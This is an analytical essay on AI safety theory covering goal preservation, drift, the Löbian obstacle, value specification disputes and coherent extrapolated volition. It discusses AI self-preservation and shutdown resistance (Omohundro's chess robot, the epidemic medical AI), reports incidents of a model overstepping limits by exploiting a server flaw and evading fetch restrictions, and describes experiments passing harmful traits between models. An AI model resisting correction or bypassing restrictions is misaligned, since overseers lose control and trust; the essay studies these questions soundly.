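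The economy serves people because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. States similarly depend on their citizens for taxes and soldiers, which gives even autocrats some reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AIs do the work and fight the wars, Kulveit and colleagues expect those reasons to weaken. Voting and consumer choice might not make up for the loss, because companies enriched by AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

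Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes that closely match Bostrom's two kinds of defeat. People might remain rich, through shares or government payments, while AIs made more and more of the decisions that matter. Or AIs might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford to live. The second outcome is less likely if people own most of the machines and can enforce their ownership, which is the secure-property answer again. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this protection would last, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

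*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. It is fair to ask for a defence of that assumption, though METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed makes an early interruption look less likely than it did in 2025. An interruption would also matter only if it lasted or if people used the time to change the rules of competition. In the example of the two growth rates, stopping all growth for a hundred periods only delays the unburdened minds by a hundred periods.

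Neither kind of gradual defeat requires a machine to disobey. Hammond and colleagues point out that AIs that faithfully serve different people may still fight if those people's interests conflict. AIs that were Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense would have more reason to agree on limits, because they would all want to benefit humanity, but they would need enough power to enforce those limits.

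## Whether a friendly machine's successors stay friendly

A friendly superintelligence with no competitors could still have unfriendly successors, because it would keep redesigning itself and might get a redesign wrong. Critics worried that later machines would drop the goals of earlier ones, but a machine can come to disobey its makers in three quite different ways:

- Its goals change. An AI built to cure diseases makes a faster version of itself, introduces a mistake, and the new version wants something else.
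- Its goals were never what its makers meant. They wanted it to cure diseases but rewarded it for reducing the number of diagnoses, so it closes the clinics.
- It keeps the goals its makers intended and defies them because of those goals. They try to switch it off during an epidemic, and it stops them because patients would die.

A friendly superintelligence would stop being friendly only if its goals changed. There is a good argument that a superintelligence would try hard to prevent such a change, but the argument applies equally to a machine with the wrong goals.

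### Why an AI would keep its goals

Suppose an AI has a utility function *U* that gives every possible outcome a score, and it always takes the action with the highest expected score. It is about to build a successor, which it can give either *U* or a different utility function *V*.

1. A successor with *U* will take whichever action has the highest expected score according to *U*. Call this action *a*.
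2. A successor with *V* will take whichever action has the highest expected score according to *V*. Call this action *b*.
3. No available action has a higher expected *U*-score than *a*, so *b* does not.
4. The AI still has *U* when it makes the decision, so it judges both successors by *U*.

In symbols, the AI compares two expected values of *U* and finds that

E[*U* | *a*] ≥ E[*U* | *b*]

The machine therefore never does better by building the successor with *V*. The argument assumes that both successors would have the same information and options, and that a successor's goals affect the world only through its actions.

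*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of an AI that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. If its factory can make a million of either, switching means a million fewer paperclips, and the AI still judges the choice by the number of paperclips. The usual human example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. He might be delighted with the results afterwards, but he has to decide beforehand, when he doesn't want anyone to die.

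In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) concluded that almost all advanced AIs would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive because it would appear whatever the AI's goal was, along with drives to protect itself and acquire resources. In a short lecture the same year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the harmless-looking example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so it will try to stop people from switching it off. It will also break into other computers and copy itself, unless somebody designs it very carefully.

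If programmers make a mistake in *U*, the AI will preserve the mistake too, as Bostrom's paperclip machine would. The argument therefore supports assuming permanent friendliness only for a machine that was friendly to begin with. Yudkowsky proposed correctable goals in 2001 to avoid this problem.

Goal preservation also makes good and bad machines harder to tell apart. The medical AI that resists shutdown during an epidemic behaves like the chess robot that resists shutdown so it can play another game. People who want to be able to correct a machine therefore need it to accept correction even when it is sure they are wrong, but the drive to preserve its goals makes it less likely to do so.

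### When an AI gains by changing its goals

Omohundro noticed three exceptions. In one, an AI might have a goal that refers to its own utility function, such as maximising the time during which that function has the value zero. In another, it might delete part of a very large utility function to save storage, if it expected never to need that part. The derivation allows this because it shows only that *V* is never *better* than *U*, and the AI has no reason to prefer either if both recommend the same actions in every situation it expects to meet. A friendly AI could therefore discard a value that it wrongly thought would never matter.

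The third exception, which Omohundro credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, is more important. An AI may want to adopt revenge as a goal if enemies who can see that goal would then leave it alone. Its goals then affect the world through what others see as well as through what it does, so the derivation no longer applies. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a brain scanner who holds a gun to someone's head and demands that they change their values. The scanner would expose pretence, so a victim who cares about the future may do best by really changing.

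In their main story, the exception saves humanity. Programmers are about to switch off an AI that wants only paperclips. It considers promising to look after them, but they can work out that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and later adds the rest of humanity. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It even searches itself for any hidden program its former self might have left to change it back.

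The same reasoning could ruin a friendly AI. Suppose a stronger rival that can read the AI's goals threatens to destroy it unless it devotes 90% of its effort to paperclips from now on. Agreeing is better by the friendly AI's own standards, because it would still do a tenth as much good as before, and if it refused it would do none. It could protect itself by adopting an overwhelming aversion to giving in, as the AI in the story does, but then it would have to let people die if the rival carried out a threat anyway.

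Miller and colleagues expect an AI without rivals to have little reason to change its goals, and one with a few powerful neighbours to make some changes. In a very competitive world, an AI might give up almost all of its original goals to survive. So a friendly machine is more likely to stay friendly if there is only one superintelligence, although the assumption that it stays friendly is logically separate from the assumption that it has no rivals.

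### Whether an AI has a definite goal to preserve

The derivation starts with an AI that already has a utility function. Omohundro thought that AIs without one would acquire one, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. In his example, a person who prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis would drive in circles forever.

An AI could stop driving in circles by giving up one of the three preferences, but which one it gives up matters a great deal:

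| Preference it gives up | Where it most wants to be |
|---|---|
| Chicago over Memphis | Memphis |
| Memphis over New York | New York |
| New York over Chicago | Chicago |

The three preferences provide no basis for deciding which to drop. An AI that started with mostly kind but inconsistent values might therefore settle on any of several goals as it became more rational, and some might be much worse for people than others. It would then have a motive to keep whichever goal it had reached. This is a serious gap in the argument for goal preservation, because human values are inconsistent too, and an AI that learns from people may learn the inconsistencies.

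### Small errors over many generations

An AI can also fail to keep its goals even if it wants to. Omohundro expected AIs to study themselves carefully before modifying themselves, because even a subtle change of goals could make them behave badly, by their present standards, for the rest of their existence. That risk gives an AI a strong motive to be careful but doesn't ensure that it can foresee what its successor will want.

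Even an exact copy of a friendly machine's goal may not keep its successor friendly if the successor understands the world differently. Suppose engineers in 1800 had built a machine to keep houses full of caloric, the fluid that many chemists then thought made things hot. Once the machine learned that there was no such fluid, it would have to decide what its goal meant. It might decide to keep people warm, or that it had nothing left to do. A machine that learned to copy and alter minds could have similar trouble with the words "human" and "harm".

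Even a small risk adds up over many redesigns. If an AI's goals have a 99% chance of surviving each one, and errors in different redesigns are independent, the chance that they survive 100 redesigns is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

| Chance that goals survive one redesign | 10 redesigns | 100 redesigns | 1,000 redesigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

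Mistakes are unlikely to cancel out, because a successor with the wrong goal will try to preserve it.

But these figures may be too pessimistic. Suppose the 1% risk is that the AI's method of checking its successors has a fatal flaw, and every generation uses the same method. If the method is sound, it works every time, so the chance of success after 100 redesigns is still 99%.

The risk may also fall as the AI gets better at checking its successors. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each redesign, the goals have about a 98% chance of never changing. If it falls more slowly, to a half of 1% at the second redesign, a third of 1% at the third and so on, the goals will almost certainly change eventually, but they still have an 87% chance of surviving a million redesigns. Critics who say that a friendly machine is bound to drift are therefore assuming that the risk doesn't fall quickly.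 Defenders of permanence have to assume that checking improves faster than the successors become harder to understand, and nobody knows which assumption is right.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

The AI could eliminate the risk by proving that its successor is safe. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with this plan and named it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

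Suppose a parent AI wants to build a child AI that takes an action only after proving that it is safe. Both use the same system of axioms and rules, called *T*. The parent can't check each of the child's actions in advance, because a cleverer child will think of actions the parent hasn't. But it can read the child's code and confirm that the child will act only on proofs in *T*. To conclude that the child is safe, the parent needs only one more principle, that any action *T* proves to be safe is safe.

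Even though the parent relies on *T* for its own decisions, it can't safely assume that every action *T* proves safe is safe. Löb showed that a system like *T* can prove "if *T* proves this statement, the statement is true" only when it can already prove the statement itself. A parent that accepted the assumption for every action could therefore prove that *any* action was safe, including poisoning a city's water supply.

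To see why, choose any action and write a sentence *L* that means "If *T* proves *L*, the action is safe." Logicians have known how to write sentences that refer to themselves since Kurt Gödel's work of 1931. The parent, working in *T*, can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose *T* proves *L*. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so *T* also proves that it proves *L*.
2. *L* says that if *T* proves *L*, the action is safe. Combining this with the previous step, *T* proves that the action is safe.
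3. By the principle, the action is safe.
4. The parent has now shown that if *T* proves *L*, the action is safe. But that is exactly what *L* says, so the parent has proved *L*.
5. It did so in *T*, so *T* proves *L*. The action is therefore safe.

None of these steps depends on what the action is.

The parent could avoid the problem by giving its child a weaker system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the child would have to give its own child a weaker system still. An AI that started a hundred levels up could build a hundred trusted generations, but each would be able to prove less than the one before, whereas self-improvement is supposed to make each generation more capable.

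### What was later done about the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some technical ways around the problem. In one of them, each agent trusts its successor's proofs for only a limited number of further generations, but doesn't know the limit. Mathematicians outside the system can show that the limit may be as large as they like. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not suggest that a real mind should reason in this odd way.

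The mathematician Nik Weaver offered other solutions in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). The parent could let its child prove theorems but never act on them, or could replace "provable" with "assertible", a concept that follows different rules. The problem also affects agents that don't rewrite themselves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about its own reasoning, and proposes two that remain consistent.

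Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport built on this in *Understanding Trust* (2025), where they looked for conditions under which an agent would trust its later self. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance.

Their simplest result concerns an agent that decides in advance what to do in every situation. Any plan in which the agent modifies itself produces the same outward behaviour as some plan in which it doesn't, so self-modification can't be an improvement if only outward behaviour matters. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already made every decision never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't foresee.

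They then proved a similar result for an agent that decides what to do one situation at a time, but they needed strong assumptions. Each modification can change only one other decision. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The world must also be "fair", meaning that an agent's success depends on how it behaves and not on how it thinks, which excludes the villain with the brain scanner. They describe their proofs as sketches and expect even the improved versions they have in mind to be "woefully unrealistic".

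The Löbian obstacle may therefore prevent a friendly AI from being certain that its successor would be safe, but it is not evidence that the successor would be dangerous. An AI willing to act on 99.99% confidence could still build a successor, though it would have to consider how the risks add up over a thousand generations.

### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on smiling faces

Preserving a machine's goals perfectly would be disastrous if those goals were never what people meant. In 2001 Hibbard proposed that the main emotion of intelligent machines should be "unconditional love for all humans". Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what they learned into more powerful machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and penalised when they weren't.

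Yudkowsky quoted this proposal in a draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* and asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He also mentioned an often-told story about a US Army neural network that was meant to spot camouflaged tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

Hibbard complained in June 2006 that he had never proposed using a network like the Army's. He said a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would certainly not mistake a molecular smiley face for a person. Yudkowsky replied that this misunderstands how the machine would get its goals. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote, so nobody hands it the code to check and send back if something is wrong. While the machine is young, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody has occasion to teach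 it that they don't count. By the time it can make them, people's frowns will be a tiny part of the total.

Six days later Yudkowsky explained that telling two things apart is different from sorting them the way someone wants. He imagined training an AI on three human smiles, which count as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, which don't. It then grows up and meets eighteen new things, including two human smiles, three smiley faces, some galaxies and some nanotechnology factories. Its makers want it to count only the two human smiles as good. But a rule that also counts the three smiley faces fits the training examples perfectly. In fact, there are

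2¹⁸ = 262,144

ways of sorting the eighteen new things into good and bad, and all of them are consistent with the first fifteen examples. A more intelligent machine can tell all eighteen apart more easily, but this doesn't give it the missing information about how its makers want them sorted.

Hibbard answered that people face the same problem and still agree about nearly everything they classify. Hardly anybody thinks a molecular smiley face is a human. He argued that an intelligent machine rewarded for classifying things as people do will learn to do so. He thought Yudkowsky's scenario was inconsistent because its machine was intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley face from a person.

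He had also changed his design in 2004, proposing two sets of learning processes, one to recognise humans and their happiness and the other to learn what makes them happy. The machine would keep updating its idea of happiness according to whether people agreed with it. Yudkowsky thought this had the same flaw, and imagined a machine surrounding itself with tiny loudspeakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!"

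Hibbard was right that a superintelligence would know what people mean by "happy" and "human". Today's language models can already tell a smiley face from a person. But this knowledge helps only if the machine has a reason to act on it. A machine can know that a smiley face is not a person and still have a goal that smiley faces satisfy, just as an adult can know that sweeteners aren't sugar and still enjoy them.

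The 2004 design tries to supply that reason by rewarding agreement with people. This is an improvement because people can still correct the machine after it leaves the laboratory. However, the machine decides who counts as a person by asking those it already counts as people. If it mistakenly counted the loudspeakers as people early on, they would have a say in who else counts. They could soon far outnumber everyone else and permanently change the machine's goals.

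Both men conceded problems with their earlier work. Hibbard rejected hard-wired values and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) lists his 2012 web page "The error in my 2001 VisFiles column". Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except a standard result in probability theory that he had rederived. He accepted that others could fairly quote the book as an example of what not to do.

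They still disagreed about how much assurance to ask for. Hibbard didn't believe anyone could prove that a machine would stay friendly for ever, and he thought learning depends on mutations and "inspired, crazy ideas" that no proof can anticipate, so he aimed to make friendliness more likely. Yudkowsky wanted a proof, which is why he spent part of the following decade on Löb's theorem. Nobody has found a satisfactory proof even for idealised agents, so Hibbard was more realistic about what designers could achieve, though that doesn't show that making friendliness likely is safe enough.

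### Traits that pass between present-day models

AI developers often train one language model on text written by another. In 2025 researchers reported an odd result of this practice, which they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a "teacher" model that it loves some animal, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers and train a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the teacher's.

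In one version of the experiment, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% afterwards. But it was only 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed the standard instructions that preceded each training example. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small addition to them. They consider subliminal learning too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

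More data can make the effect stronger. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to be evil and trained student models on its answers to unrelated tasks. AI judges rated 10.7% of a student's answers unsafe after 10,000 training examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a student of an ordinary teacher. A developer who tested a small sample of the data might miss the danger in the full set. The study also used LoRA, so it doesn't resolve Nief and colleagues' main objection.

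In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) studied a case closer to ordinary practice. They made two versions of one model, one that tended to accept a risk of hurting people to meet a business target and one that tended to avoid that risk. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen trained student models on only the correct answers, then gave the students new business dilemmas.

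| Model | Avoids harm after training to avoid it, or from a teacher that does | Avoids harm after training to accept it, or from a teacher that does |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (Qwen3-32B) | 56.3% | 24.9% |
| Student (Qwen2.5-7B) | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Student (Granite-4.1-8B) | 51.5% | 28.1% |

The teachers differed by 31.4 percentage points and the Qwen students by 27.7, or about 88% as much. If each generation kept 88% of the difference between its teachers, about 28% of the original difference would remain after ten generations. This is only an illustration, since Tang and Yen tested one generation. The effect was weaker when the teacher was another company's model, and it did not extend consistently to whether students refused harmful requests.

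Students inherited good dispositions as well as bad ones. Students of the Qwen teacher that avoided harm were more careful than they had been before training. But nobody had to choose or describe a trait for students to inherit it, so a developer could pass on a bad one by accident. Tang and Yen found that additional safety training based on people's preferences made students more careful, but students of the teacher that accepted harm remained less careful than students of the original model. Removing 2% of the training text, at the points where the two teachers would have continued differently, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

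These experiments show that reading a successor's training material is not enough to know what it will be like. They are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because none of the teachers was trying to preserve its goals. A superintelligence that wanted to preserve its goals could repeat the experiments and adjust its training methods. Successors are more at risk while AIs help to train each other but don't yet understand how their traits pass on.

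### Models that work around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several cases in which its model Claude did things it should not have done. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal effects and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

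Getting round a restriction to reach some data resembles Omohundro's 2008 prediction that an intelligent machine would treat barriers as "problems to solve". A model would behave this way if its goals gave weight to finishing a task but too little to the limits on how it may do so. Its goals needn't have changed since training or include harming people. These cases are therefore better evidence that developers have trouble getting goals right in the first place than that a friendly machine would later become unfriendly.

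These incidents are also not evidence that Claude defends its goals against its makers, since that would require it to resist correction. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic could do this because it controls what Claude can reach. People might not have that control over a superintelligence, and they would then need its consent to change its goals if those goals were wrong.

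## Friendly to whom, and who decides

Even a machine that never changes its goals has to get them from somebody. In 2001 Yudkowsky put off most of the question of who that should be. He relied on nearly everyone agreeing that extinction would be bad, and left most other choices to the individual. In May 2004 he proposed a way for a Friendly AI to act on behalf of a whole species whose members want different things. He called it collective volition, and later coherent extrapolated volition.

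### What Fred wants

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) explains volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's term, is box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. A friend who knows where the diamond is and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him.

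The AI would do something similar for everyone now alive, modeling each person's mind and working out how their wishes would change with more knowledge and more time to think. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week.

People also have feelings they would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is hatred, although he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to grow out of it. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, the AI would not count his wish to kill. The AI would also have to estimate how people would influence each other as they grew wiser together, because people don't form their opinions in isolation.

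Yudkowsky warned people not to override each other's wishes based on what they think the other person really wants. He thought humans were bad at guessing what their friends would want, and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. A politician who claims to know what Fred really wants should leave him alone if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. Yudkowsky thought different precautions applied to a superintelligence. If it warned Fred that his wish would kill him, then granted the wish because he insisted, Yudkowsky thought it would be little better than a murderer.

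### What counts as agreement

The AI would act only where the extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky named three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you had it and complain if you didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. At a short distance you would agree as soon as you heard the explanation, and at a long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

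He defined coherence as strong agreement among many people whose wishes on the matter have little muddle or spread, without strong disagreement from others. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%.

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be more reluctant to make things happen than to prevent them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

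Two days later he partly changed his mind. If changing the rules required a compromise among everyone, people might never get rid of a bad rule the programmers had chosen. He decided that the rules about influence might belong in a pleasant future world and not in the AI's starting procedure. The procedure was only meant as a way to ask humanity what it wanted next, which might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all.

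He worried that people would enjoy arguing about the answer more than working on the problem. Members of SL4 who wanted to speculate about the answer had to donate $10 to the Singularity Institute for 48 hours of argument, or $1,000 for a pass that lasted until the Singularity.

### Three ways to live

Suppose that 40% of people want to live in farming villages without advanced machines, 35% want to live in cities, and 25% want to become uploads. The AI has extrapolated everyone's wishes, and these differences remain. Yudkowsky gave no formula for coherence, but he said it should be easier to counter than to create, so this example counts opposition twice:

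coherence = support − 2 × opposition

Support is the share of people in favour multiplied by how strongly they feel, from 0 to 10. Opposition works the same way.

| Proposal | Villagers (40%) | City people (35%) | Uploads (25%) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may murder | +10 | +10 | +10 | 10 |
| Everyone lives in a village | +8 | −6 | −9 | −5.5 |
| Everyone lives in a city | −6 | +8 | −6 | −5.0 |
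| Everyone becomes an upload | −9 | −6 | +8 | −9.4 |
| Each group lives as it likes, and nobody minds | +8 | +8 | +8 | 8 |
| Each group lives as it likes, but villagers think uploading is wrong | −7 | +8 | +8 | −0.8 |

The AI prevents murder and forces no way of life on anyone. Whether it also guarantees each group the right to live as it likes depends on how much people care about what their neighbours do. If the villagers object strongly enough to uploading, there is no agreement either to protect it or to ban it (a ban would score −6.8), so the AI does nothing.

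Doing nothing would favour whichever group was already stronger, though, because the groups would have to settle the matter themselves by any means short of murder. The villagers, for example, might buy up the power stations.

Even about murder, the three groups agree less than they seem to. The villagers may call uploading murder if it destroys the original brain. The uploads may call it murder to delete a copy of a person, while the villagers see only the deletion of a file. The AI could rely on agreement only in cases that all three groups recognise as murder.

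Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to remove many disagreements, since some depend on mistakes about facts and others on feelings that people would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds cancel out, because Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, reinforce each other. This is a reason for hope about wars between peoples, but it helps less with the three groups, because a villager may oppose uploading out of love for the people she thinks it will kill.

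### Whether the wishes would converge

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubted that the method would give a usable answer. He argued that a prediction of what people would come to want is a set of probabilities for many different futures, and that there may be no single wish common to all of them. He pointed out that even the laws of physics are not settled, and he found it hard to imagine even a very powerful machine making the prediction converge. An AI that found no common wish would not act, while other groups went on building superintelligences by other methods.

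The Singularity Institute seems never to have answered this critique directly, but Yudkowsky's writings on the proposal contain most of a reply. In 2004 he acknowledged that humanity might not want anything coherent, and said the AI should then stop safely and visibly instead of forcing an answer. He also pointed out that the AI would not need to predict any particular person's views. It might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some statement, without knowing which people.

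The nearest thing to a later reply is Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page that Yudkowsky and others last updated in August 2023. It distinguishes partial from complete failure to find agreement. If people's extrapolated wishes disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should leave the toppings alone and still stop a paperclip maker from killing everyone. If the method finds no agreement even about the paperclip maker, its designers have probably chosen a silly definition of what people want and should think again.

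This largely answers Hibbard's point about uncertainty, since new discoveries in physics are unlikely to change many people's wish not to be murdered. But designers who keep rejecting definitions until they get an answer they like have chosen the answer themselves. Yudkowsky saw this danger and wanted them to try very few definitions. Hibbard's practical point also still holds, because an AI that shuts down for lack of agreement can't protect anyone from the next AI project.

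A worse difficulty than uncertainty is that what people end up wanting may depend on the order in which they meet ideas. A young man who would become a monk if he read one book first, and a surgeon if he read another first, has no single extrapolated wish about how to live. Yudkowsky conceded that different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs. He wanted the AI to leave options open in such cases, which is sensible when it can wait but doesn't help when the decision is urgent.

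### Values before the answer

Hibbard's other main objection was that a machine needs values before it can discover any. Working out what humanity wants takes a superintelligence, and the machine needs values to guide it while it is learning to be one. The clearest examples of intelligence in nature, human brains and evolution, depend heavily on reinforcement, repeating what succeeds by some standard. He thought an intelligence without reinforcement would be much less efficient, and perhaps impossible. He proposed that the machine value human happiness, which led to the dispute over smiling faces.

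In May 2003 he had made the same complaint about the 2001 design, and Yudkowsky had admitted that the theory was unfinished until somebody could specify how to teach the AI. Yudkowsky thought a young AI should not act in the real world at all. If it had to, it might as well do what its programmer said, perhaps with a veto of its own, because it would understand people and the world less well than the programmer did.

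The 2004 proposal does not remove this problem. In June that year Yudkowsky wrote on SL4 that, if everything worked, humanity's volition would be the same process that made decisions about the AI's own code, not something external that an independent AI would try to satisfy. That describes the finished machine, but he also wrote that one "cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", so programmers would have to spend years getting a first version good enough to ask the question.

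The Arbital page goes further towards Hibbard's position. It calls extrapolated volition far too difficult for a first attempt, and recommends that the first powerful AI instead carry out some limited task that puts people out of immediate danger. Different people can agree in advance to try extrapolated volition with a second AI. This is more realistic, but whoever builds or controls the first AI will have to choose its task before anyone has extrapolated humanity's wishes.

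### A majority that wants something terrible

Convergence would not be reassuring if people converged on cruelty. Yudkowsky considered a case in which only 20% of humanity turned out to be nice. The other 80% might allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule would not harm the voters. They might also vote to exclude the 20% from all later decisions. He called this "a real possibility" under his own proposal, as he understood it.

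He refused to have the programmers prevent it by writing in a bill of rights, because he regarded that as taking over the world. To explain why, he imagined members of al-Qaeda building a superintelligence and sincerely fearing a mistake. They would ignore advice to follow American values, just as he would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. But each side could advise the other to extrapolate the wishes of everyone on Earth, and he decided to follow the advice he would give them.

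The programmers could still refuse to go ahead. They might appoint a "Last Judge", one tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. He thought they should have at most three attempts, because choosing between three outcomes already gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future.

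Yudkowsky also described a weakness of relying on a judge, which is that a judge who stops whatever horrifies him may stop an improvement as well as an atrocity. Even an American who opposed slavery in 1800 might have been horrified to see marriages between black and white people in the America of 2000.

The Arbital page suggests a more complicated check. First the AI extrapolates everyone's wishes. Then it extrapolates only the wishes of those who contributed to the project, who can accept or reject the first result but not edit it. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone's wishes again, leaving out any part of a person's will that would ignore others if it had unchecked power. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down.

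This protects against the 80%, but it gives the people who build and pay for the machine a veto that nobody else has. It also leaves open how to count everyone. A reader who commented on the page noted that equal weight could go to each living person, each creature whose wishes the AI can extrapolate, or each human who has ever lived. Rich people might prefer to count by present influence, and parents of large families might want to include future generations. The commenter thought no option stood out enough to prevent an argument. Equal shares would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

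Yudkowsky replied that only living humans should be counted, because they are the ones who can object and because the line is simple to draw. They can still choose to protect animals or honour the dead. He included infants and isolated tribes because it would be mean to ignore powerless people who will have to live in the result. This is a reasonable way to avoid a fight, but it makes the moral standing of animals depend on whether enough humans care about them.

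Even the method of bargaining can be fatal. One proposal would let people negotiate, on the understanding that if talks fail, the AI will pick one person at random and do what that person wants. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the talks fail, the others can expect

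0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than getting nothing, which counts as zero. They would therefore do better to give the 1% the entire future in return for a promise to create no hell. In 2023 Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the rule. He added that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, perhaps including himself, was not smart enough to build the machine.

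### Hibbard's case for regulation

Even a fair way of combining wishes matters only if the machine's owners choose to use it. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) called the institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any regulations from Congress would be "completely unworkable", and argued that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle Friendliness well. Hibbard replied that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions.

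He thought researchers would have little say anyway. The most powerful AIs would run on "the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. Companies would give their AIs the aim of making a profit, and governments would want political and military power. They would not be stopped by the institute's guidelines, which did not strictly define words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", so a company could define them to suit itself. Only a strong public movement, leading to a government agency that monitored AI projects, could make these organisations protect everyone's interests.

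The next day Yudkowsky answered, "There is nothing to fight over." He said that neither women nor black people could vote in the United States in 1900 (in fact some could), and that people of the future would probably find his own generation just as barbaric. He argued that fixing any one group's values in a machine would therefore be a mistake even for that group, and that the machine needed the human ability to improve morally. Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it a representative set, and he found it hard to believe that anyone with that much understanding would use it for something "so small and mean". He thought everyone else who tried would destroy the world by accident, and so was "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

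He said that Hibbard's advice suited a different kind of AI. The advice assumed that AIs are tools that do what their owners want, that everyone's AI improves gradually at about the same rate, and that officials can tell from a design whether it is safe. He rejected all three assumptions. He was worried about programs that could rapidly improve themselves, and said that if Hibbard's picture was right, he might "write it off as ordinary politics".

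Hibbard set out his position more fully on 26 May. Governments could ban AI, leave it alone or regulate it. He thought a ban was technically impossible, and that without regulation the chance of an unsafe AI was close to 1. He did not want regulation yet, because nobody had built an intelligent machine and it would only hinder research. He expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, which would give the public time to become alarmed and politicians time to act.

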